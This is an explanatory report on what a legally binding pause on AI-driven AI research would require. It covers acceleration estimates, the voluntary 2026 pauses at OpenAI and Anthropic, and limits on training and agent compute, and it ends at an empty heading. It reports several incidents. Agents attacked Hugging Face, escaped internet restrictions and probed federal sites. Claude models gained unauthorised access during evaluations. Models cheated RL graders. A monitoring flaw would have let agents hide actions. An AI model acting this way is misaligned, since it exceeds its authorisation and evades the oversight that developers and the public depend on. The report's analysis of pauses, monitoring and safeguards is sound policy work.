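# What a mandatory pause on AI-driven AI research would require in practice

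## What is AI-driven AI research, and who wants it paused?

AI-driven AI research is work to improve AI in which AI systems write the code, run the experiments or choose what to try next. A mandatory pause would be a legally binding order to stop some or all of this work temporarily. Support for a pause grew during 2026, as developers reported that their current models were doing a growing share of the work on the next ones.

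### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, begins as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text and code, split into small units called tokens, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it takes. By a common rule of thumb, this is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest runs use clusters of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

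A network that has only been pretrained can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers shape its skills and behaviour through post-training. They show it worked examples, collect ratings of its answers, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program and a grader rewards successful attempts. Much of a model's ability to carry out long tasks on its own comes from post-training.

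Both stages rely on many small experiments to test new ideas, most of which fail. A researcher tries a different network design or mixture of data on a small model, then checks whether any gain holds at larger sizes before using it in the main run.

Progress in AI depends on computing power, algorithms, data and researchers' labour, which can to some extent substitute for one another. For example, an algorithmic advance that halves the computing power needed for a given result has the same effect on that work as doubling the size of the cluster. AI now supplies part of the labour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. Models also supply training data by writing practice tasks and grading the answers.

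### The loop of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build a more capable successor, which is then better at helping to build the next model. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out. Suppose a new model doubles the research a laboratory does in a month. If the next improvement of the same size needs three times as much research as the last, it will take 50% longer to arrive. If it needs only one and a half times as much, it will arrive sooner, and the one after that may come sooner still. Limited computing power can also slow the loop, because faster researchers may still have to wait for chips.

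In its full form, AI-driven AI research involves no humans. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. Anthropic's researchers use models mainly as assistants, and outside assessors concluded in November 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The assessors did see signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

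People use "recursive self-improvement" for both versions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it "is starting to happen" across the industry, and he clearly meant the partial kind. The ambiguity is harmless in an essay, but a legal order would have to define the term. Without a definition, a ban could be read broadly to forbid most of what Anthropic's researchers do every day, or strictly to forbid nothing that anyone is doing yet.

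### How much AI speeds up research now

The most detailed outside measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explained that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed key employees in about 15 sessions. METR published its findings on 5 November.

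METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages of the report reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi. METR's staff also made an overall judgement using evidence beyond the index. They put the current pace of progress at around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

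METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. CNA reported this figure along with METR's warning that it was uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

The estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists both among METR's own caveats. METR also thought the estimate might be too low, if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again. A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.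 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but told critics that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in The Indian Express.

Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, which sounds like the opposite of what METR reported. The finding is in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical and safety document released with the model in September 2026. thezvi gives the card's estimate of the speed-up as at least 1.5 times.

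METR's 1.9 measures the growth of capabilities from every cause, whereas Anthropic was asking whether AI alone had doubled the pace and kept it there. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would bring it to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is short of a doubling. METR also used different data. A later Anthropic card, for the model Haiku 5.5, put the overall acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The September and November findings can therefore both be right. That is not very reassuring, however, because METR's range of uncertainty extends well above two. Based on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

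Some estimates for individual workers are much larger. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model judged themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because a faster worker does not make the whole company faster in proportion. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be.

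Counts of code are firmer evidence, but they need interpreting. Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Because coding is only part of research, Kwa (2026) put the figure through several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025 and that code has not become more verbose. Kwa described the conclusion as his own opinion and noted that colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because computing power and data do not double with it.

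METR's estimate implies that if a pause removed AI's whole contribution at Anthropic and nothing else changed, capabilities would still grow at about 1.2 times the old rate. Human researchers with large clusters made rapid progress before research agents (AI systems that carry out research tasks over many steps with limited supervision) became useful. On these figures, stopping AI-driven research would remove most of the recent acceleration but leave the older trend in place.

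The measurement also depended on access to Anthropic's internal models. thezvi observes that anyone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument was untenable given the internal models. A government that watched only released products would have learned of the change late.

### Pause, slowdown, waiting period and ban

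A pause stops a named activity until a set date or until some condition holds, while a slowdown lets it continue at a lower rate. Industry leaders who speak of "pacing" mean a slowdown. Amodei explained in September that the word meant companies should take enough time to make their models safe and have outside evaluators confirm it, not that they should halt model training or technical progress. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in remarks carried by The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'."

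A waiting period is narrower than either. For a fixed time after training a new model, a developer may not use it to make later models more capable. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period in November 2026. Research with older models can continue during that time, so the rule delays each round of AI-driven improvement without stopping the process.

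A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. A pause can have the same effect if the condition for ending it is never met. For example, an order that lasts until researchers have shown self-improvement to be safe would be permanent if they never could.

A government could respond to AI speeding up its own development in graduated steps, starting with mild ones such as reporting duties and outside inspection. The most severe step is a mandatory pause.

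### Who wants what

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, wants an internationally enforced halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead it, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to control such a system and that one careless developer would be enough to cause disaster. On this view, pausing only AI-driven research would not be enough, because human researchers would keep working towards superintelligence.

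The Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, has focused on recursive self-improvement. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), its policy director, Mark Brakel, urged countries to press companies to limit it immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". He also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned them against shielding companies from liability. He did not specify which activities the limit would cover.

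Employees of the AI companies have been more cautious. Their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for work on the ability to slow AI development. This is a smaller request than the one in CBS News' headline, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, because people can want that ability and still disagree about when to use it.

Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes stopping it. In September he cited AI's growing role in building its successors and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that current models provide plenty of evidence, and that an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce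 the risk. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

These are objections to halting AI development as a whole, and they apply less directly to an order that leaves human-led research and existing products alone. Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", so he and Brakel are closer on what needs restraining than their language suggests. But the argument about authoritarian states also applies to a narrow pause if the research it stops is what keeps a country ahead.

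Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different scheme on 30 November 2026. In a statement for OpenAI, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. The main measure would be perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, and a lower score is better. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show above all that people can still monitor the model.

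A developer that failed such a test would have to stop there, so the scheme includes a conditional halt. But it limits how capable a model may become, however much of the research is automated. Below the threshold, a company could automate all of its research.

Others oppose any general slowdown. The Indian Express reported that President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call for one, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and his administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

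## What did the voluntary pauses of 2026 stop, and what did they leave running?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their own work more than once in 2026 without a government order. Most of the pauses followed security failures in which a model reached systems it was supposed to stay out of, and neither company was trying to stop AI-driven research itself. The pauses are still the most direct evidence so far of what happens inside a frontier developer when some of its research stops.

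OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) give the companies' own accounts of the summer. Most of the restrictions applied to reinforcement learning (RL), which takes place in environments. Each environment combines practice tasks, the tools for attempting them and a grader that scores the attempts.

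| Dates | Developer | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Outside check of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Flawed RL environments | Changes to production RL environments | Testing and repair of environments | About a month | None reported |
| From July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Other research, customer products | Two weeks | None reported; outsiders on site reviewed monitoring |
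| To 28 August 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack, fast internal progress | Largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Longer than two weeks | None reported |
| From 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Signs of critical cyber capability in the model Astra | Astra work outside the most secure environments | Astra work inside them, other models | Varied by workload | None reported |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Unauthorised access by Claude models during evaluations | Cyber evaluations, higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments | None reported |
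| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | Research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Security tests by AI agents, less capable models | 11 days | None reported |
| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | No incident; higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Other research, safety and security work | At least six weeks | None reported |

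### OpenAI's summer restrictions

OpenAI began restricting its own research on 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It first shut down the service that ran isolated programs for training. It also paused inference (running a model to produce output) for any frontier model in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could restart.

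For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped RL on its latest models intended for deployment. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer, and used smaller runs to study how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September.

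A separate restriction began on 7 August, after OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required all Astra work to run in its most secure research environments. Some training and evaluation already met the new standard, but much of the rest stayed paused until engineers had moved it, starting with safety and alignment work.

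When work restarted, OpenAI also began requiring automated monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model before Astra. It estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored inference.

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) later showed what the company's researchers did with the chips they could no longer use for Astra. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

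If Astra-class work had been using 1,000 chips, it would have lost 592 of them, while other models gained about 500. Since that gain was a 17.2% increase, the other models must already have been using about 2,900. The total would have fallen about 2%, from roughly 3,930 chips to 3,840.

In July, OpenAI shut down the service that all the training runs depended on, and computing for RL dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. This reduced the total, whereas restricting one model mostly moved the work elsewhere. These figures cover only one company's RL workloads, and the Astra comparison covers only a week, so the 85% may not hold in other cases. But a longer restriction would give researchers more time to find other uses for the chips, and OpenAI expects computing power freed by new controls to go to other research.

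The restrictions on Astra probably displaced some safety work too. Most of the Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August was used to test the new safety and security measures. An order that froze all work on a dangerous model would also stop the experiments meant to make the model less dangerous, unless the order exempted them.

AI-driven research as a whole did not visibly slow. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level that month since the company began counting in January 2025, even though OpenAI's largest run was on hold for most of the month. Growth in available computing power accounts for some of this, and a count of experiments doesn't measure their value.

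### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In a statement carried by the Press Trust of India, the company said tool use was "defined broadly".

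This restriction came closer than any other pause of the year to stopping AI-driven research, because an agent without tools cannot run the experiments it proposes. But it did not cover less capable models, and researchers could presumably keep using those as agents.

Accounts differ on what triggered the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI made the decision a few hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI later attributed the pause to the research model that had reached the internet.

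The length of OpenAI's pause is also uncertain. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed RL and internal inference with its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, but OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. If the wider halt began only then, it lasted about six days.

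The public also learned about the restart late. OpenAI disclosed it on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In mid-October, anyone relying on the company's announcements could have believed that its most capable models were still idle.

AI agents did some of the work that allowed OpenAI to end its pause. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including routes to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it restarted training. A mandatory pause that banned all use of agents would have ruled out this kind of testing.

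Reuters, following a Wall Street Journal report, wrote on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, but its developer can still use it for research unless a separate rule prevents that.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic began its April freeze because it was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It had also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this can teach a model to conceal how it reached an answer. For about a month, Anthropic allowed changes to its production environments only as part of an overhaul. It flagged more than 10% of these environments and reinstated those only after repairing them.

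During the spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left pretraining or RL for a time to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built an automatic detector for attempts to escape. By 31 August "the majority of RL" had resumed, which suggests that the pause had affected more than a handful of unusual tasks. Some environments remained paused pending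 manual review or a better detector.

*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, described both companies' summer measures as substantial but far short of a full pause. It said that Fable 5.1, a new model Anthropic had just released, had probably finished training some time earlier and needed only its pre-release checks. A pause on training can leave a queue of trained models, so releases may continue for weeks after training stops.

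In November Anthropic delayed a whole pretraining run. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would not begin pretraining its next model until at least January, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

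Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training could begin. That gives the delay a purpose and an earliest end date, but an outsider would need the standards in a testable form to judge in January whether Anthropic had met them.

Meanwhile, other research continued, subject to the new 14-day waiting period. Anthropic was improving its RL environments and pretraining data, partly to make models better aligned, and was assessing the safety of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. Improvements found during the delay could go into the January run, which might then produce a more capable model than a November run would have. Delaying a training run by six weeks can therefore delay progress by less than six weeks.

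### What carries over to a compulsory pause

Each of these pauses applied to a named kind of run, model or environment rather than to research as a whole, so engineers could tell what to switch off. A government could write an order the same way, and could copy OpenAI's practice of restarting workloads individually once each met a standard. It would need enough technical staff to approve the restarts, or the review would prolong the pause.

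The companies' categories would be harder to use in a mandatory pause. OpenAI decided which models were "intended for deployment", and Anthropic decided which environments were "higher-risk". A company that has chosen to pause gains little by misusing its own categories, but a company under an order could call a model an experiment and keep training it. The law would therefore need definitions that an outsider could apply without relying on the company's intentions.

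Staff reassignments may not carry over to a mandatory pause either. Anthropic moved people to security and alignment because it wanted that work done. A company forced to stop one kind of training could instead move its researchers to whatever capabilities work remained legal, and the small experiments that continued in 2026 would give them enough to work on.

Outside checking was the weakest part of the voluntary pauses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each had one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, which overlapped with the two-week halt. But according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they were there to review the company's monitoring system as it had stood on or before 21 July. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of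 actions. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR of its summer incidents, but that is also not a check on whether training had stopped.

Detecting hidden work mattered less while the pauses were voluntary, because a developer that did not want to stop could carry on, although it might exaggerate a pause to win public credit. A legal order would give it a much stronger reason to hide continued work, and the public accounts of the 2026 pauses contain no tested method for detecting that.

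The voluntary pauses are also poor evidence of how a developer would cope with several months without its most capable research agents. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and could take its rivals' releases into account. OpenAI's broadest halt lasted 11 days at most. Anthropic's November delay was longer but covered only pretraining, and Amodei still regarded six weeks as substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

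Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the company's summer pause as a positive sign. In remarks quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. A developer that pauses voluntarily decides for itself how much time is enough, as OpenAI did when it promised in September to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A mandatory pause would require naming someone else to make that judgement.

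A company can also weaken a voluntary commitment before it is needed. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI delayed Astra six months later, a White House official said the company had informed the administration "voluntarily".

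## Should a pause freeze training runs or the computing power given to research agents?

A mandatory pause could stop developers from training successor models (models meant to be more capable than their current best), or it could cut off the computing power that research agents use. A limit on training is easier to define, because a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it, but most of the research would continue. A freeze on agents' computing power targets AI-driven research more directly, but people could still train bigger models. It is also hard to separate an agent's work from a person's inside a shared cluster. An order meant to slow the research as well as its results would probably need both measures.

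### Limits on training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that limits how many operations a training run can use. They intend the treaty to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, perhaps for decades. A government could put the same kind of limit in an order that lasts for a much shorter time.

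| Size of run | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Over 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Before a monitored run, the responsible government would give an international technical body the training code, the training data and the expected number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could allow larger runs for work it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days.

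The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the leading models of the time to leave a margin for better algorithms. A government that wanted only a short pause might set a higher limit, but an efficient new method would then be more likely to produce a successor within it.

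The separate limit on post-training would stop a developer from substantially improving an existing large model with another big run. Without it, an order could freeze pretraining and still allow large reinforcement learning runs. The order would also have to count successive runs on the same model together, or a developer could split one large run into several legal ones.

Inspectors can count operations only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Governments would register the location, type and number of the chips and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 to match the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²²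 operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore complete a run that should be monitored, but would struggle to complete a banned one.

### What a training freeze leaves running

Researchers could still look for better methods during a training freeze. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. After a year at that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that previously took 3 × 10²⁴, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 used. To hold capabilities steady, the government would have to cut the limit by the same factor every year, along with the minimum size of the clusters it monitored.

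Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on its own cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A developer that found something similar during a pause could save it for the first large run afterwards. Ordinary research also helps. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei expected smaller-scale work to recover some, but by no means all, of the time lost to Anthropic's pretraining delay.

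For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research aimed at making general AI systems more capable. They wanted their draft treaty to take effect before AI could automate much of that research. Once AI can do this, they argue, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive measures. Research agents were already doing a growing share of developers' work by late 2026, so a government that adopted only the treaty's training limits would be applying them in conditions that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

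A training threshold does not count inference, which takes about a third as many operations per token as training. Agents based on a model with 100 billion parameters could process five trillion tokens, using about 10²⁴ operations, without adding to the total that the threshold limits.

### How much research needs a large cluster

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) investigated whether limits on computing power would also hold back algorithmic advances. Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, listed 36 pretraining advances used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original paper on an advance gave enough detail, he estimated how many operations the experiments had used and how fast the hardware was.

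About half of the advances would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that about 10²¹ operations were enough for around half of the advances. Eight H100s running at half their rated speed would perform that many in about three days. The experiments in the original transformer paper needed only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on a single machine with eight older chips. Barnett concluded that limits on computing power alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

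An order that limits hardware can stop research that a limit on operations would allow. A quarter of the advances used a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took almost no operations but required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so a limit of eight H100s would have stopped it even though a limit on operations would not.

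Barnett's numbers probably understate how much computing power a laboratory uses for research. They come from published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. They also exclude post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully, by running smaller experiments and abandoning poor ideas sooner. The finding that half the advances fit under a tight limit is therefore a rough guide to how much research could continue under such a limit.

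Some advances are also hard to recognise in small experiments. Scher reports that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found this for several of the most consequential advances, because their benefits differ between small and large training runs. He also cites experienced practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small tests and then scale poorly. During a training freeze, researchers could collect promising ideas, but they would not know which ones worked at full size until the freeze ended, and some would turn out to be worthless.

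Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop a new advance grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding advances that used negligible operations. If the trend continues, the median advance in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues' limit on a single training run is also 10²⁴ operations, but the median covers all the experiments behind an advance, and each of them could be well below the limit. A monthly budget for all of a laboratory's computation would therefore restrain this kind of research much more than a limit on the size of each run.

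### Limits on what research agents use

Research agents use computing power in two ways. One is inference, which means running the model itself as it reads results, writes code and decides what to try. The other is running the experiments the agent launches, many of which are small training runs.

If a government capped only the computing power agents use for inference, they would do less thinking and coding, but the agents still running could launch large experiments. If it capped only the computing power for experiments, agents could still design them and have people submit them. Capping both would help, but the order would still have to define which experiments count as an agent's. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so a rule covering every experiment that used AI-written code would cover nearly all of the company's research. A rule covering only experiments that an agent started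 on its own would be easy to avoid, because a person could approve each one with a click.

A developer would probably have to divide its cluster into pools. A hypothetical laboratory with 10,000 H100 equivalents might use 4,000 to serve customers, 3,000 to train its next model, 2,000 for experiments and 1,000 to run research agents. An order could close the agents' pool and prevent agents from sending jobs to the other three. Researchers could still use the model through the customer service, so the order would have to forbid that too.

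The laboratory would then have 1,000 spare chips. If it gave them to its human researchers, their computing power for experiments would rise by half. OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra had a similar effect, because most of the computing power went to other models. To prevent this, a government would have to require the laboratory to leave the chips idle or use them only for specified purposes, such as serving customers.

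The government could give agents a budget of operations instead of closing a pool. Barnett suggests budgets that reset every month, or after an audit has found no prohibited work. A budget would be more flexible, since the laboratory could choose its most valuable projects, but someone would have to count the operations reliably. Reinforcement learning would make that difficult, because a model in training uses inference to produce huge numbers of attempts at practice tasks. An inspector could not tell from the volume of inference alone whether a model was practising programming or doing research.

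A government would also need to know how each developer divides its computing power between research, training and customers. OpenAI's figures for August cover only reinforcement learning, so the government could not tell from them what share of its total capacity went to research agents or to customers. Without that information, the government could set a cap that looked strict but was higher than what the agents were already using, or one that forced the developer to take chips away from customers. The order could begin by requiring every developer to report its usage over the previous few months, which would give the government a baseline.

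Even a perfectly enforced cap on agents would leave people free to train larger models, so the older trend in capabilities would continue.

### Whether labour or computing power limits research

The effect of freezing agents depends on how well the remaining researchers could use the computing power left to them. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much frontier research is limited by computing power, and that studies of automated research disagree. He cites Whitfill and Wu (2025) and Davidson (2025) on the question.

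The main disagreement is over whether thinking can replace experiments. Researchers with plenty of time but few chips can plan their tests more carefully and stop failures earlier, as Barnett expects they would under a cap. If they can do this well enough, extra labour makes up for the missing computing power. But if researchers can judge the best ideas only in large runs, careful planning will help little, and a large team of agents will spend much of its time waiting for chips.

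Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

Y = (½Lʳ + ½Kʳ)^(1/r)

Here Y is the rate of research progress, L is research labour (including the work of agents) and K is the computing power available for experiments. All three start at 1. The higher the exponent r, the more easily one input can replace the other. As r approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, known as the Cobb-Douglas form.

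Suppose that freezing agents cuts research labour to a tenth and leaves computing power for experiments unchanged. When r is 0.5, the labour term is half the square root of 0.1, or about 0.16. Adding 0.5 for computing power and squaring the total gives 0.43, so progress continues at 43% of its earlier rate. The table gives results for other values of r and for two variations on the order.

| Exponent | Labour cut tenfold | Labour cut tenfold, experiment computing up by half | Both cut tenfold |
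|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (easy to substitute) | 43% | 59% | 10% |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32% | 39% | 10% |
| −1 (hard to substitute) | 18% | 19% | 10% |

If labour and computing power are hard to substitute for each other, freezing research agents has a large effect, and the chips it frees up hardly matter. If they are easy to substitute, giving those chips to human researchers undoes a good part of the freeze. Cutting both inputs tenfold has the same effect however easily one replaces the other, so a government could cap both without settling that question first. But the cap on computing power would also restrict human-led research, because it would cover experiments run by people.

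The results are sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. A laboratory that already has more research labour than its chips can support would lose less from a freeze. If labour had a weight of 20%, the result for an exponent of −1 would rise from 18% to 36%.

Current evidence also suggests a cut smaller than tenfold. By METR's estimates, removing AI's contribution would reduce Anthropic's progress to about 62% of its current rate. With equal weights and unchanged computing power, that corresponds to a 2.2- to 3-fold cut in labour, depending on the exponent. This is consistent with Kwa's estimate that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, although both estimates are rough. A freeze imposed at the end of 2026 would therefore probably slow research by much less than the first column of the table shows, though the effect would grow as agents took over more of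 the work.

### Blocking models above a capability threshold

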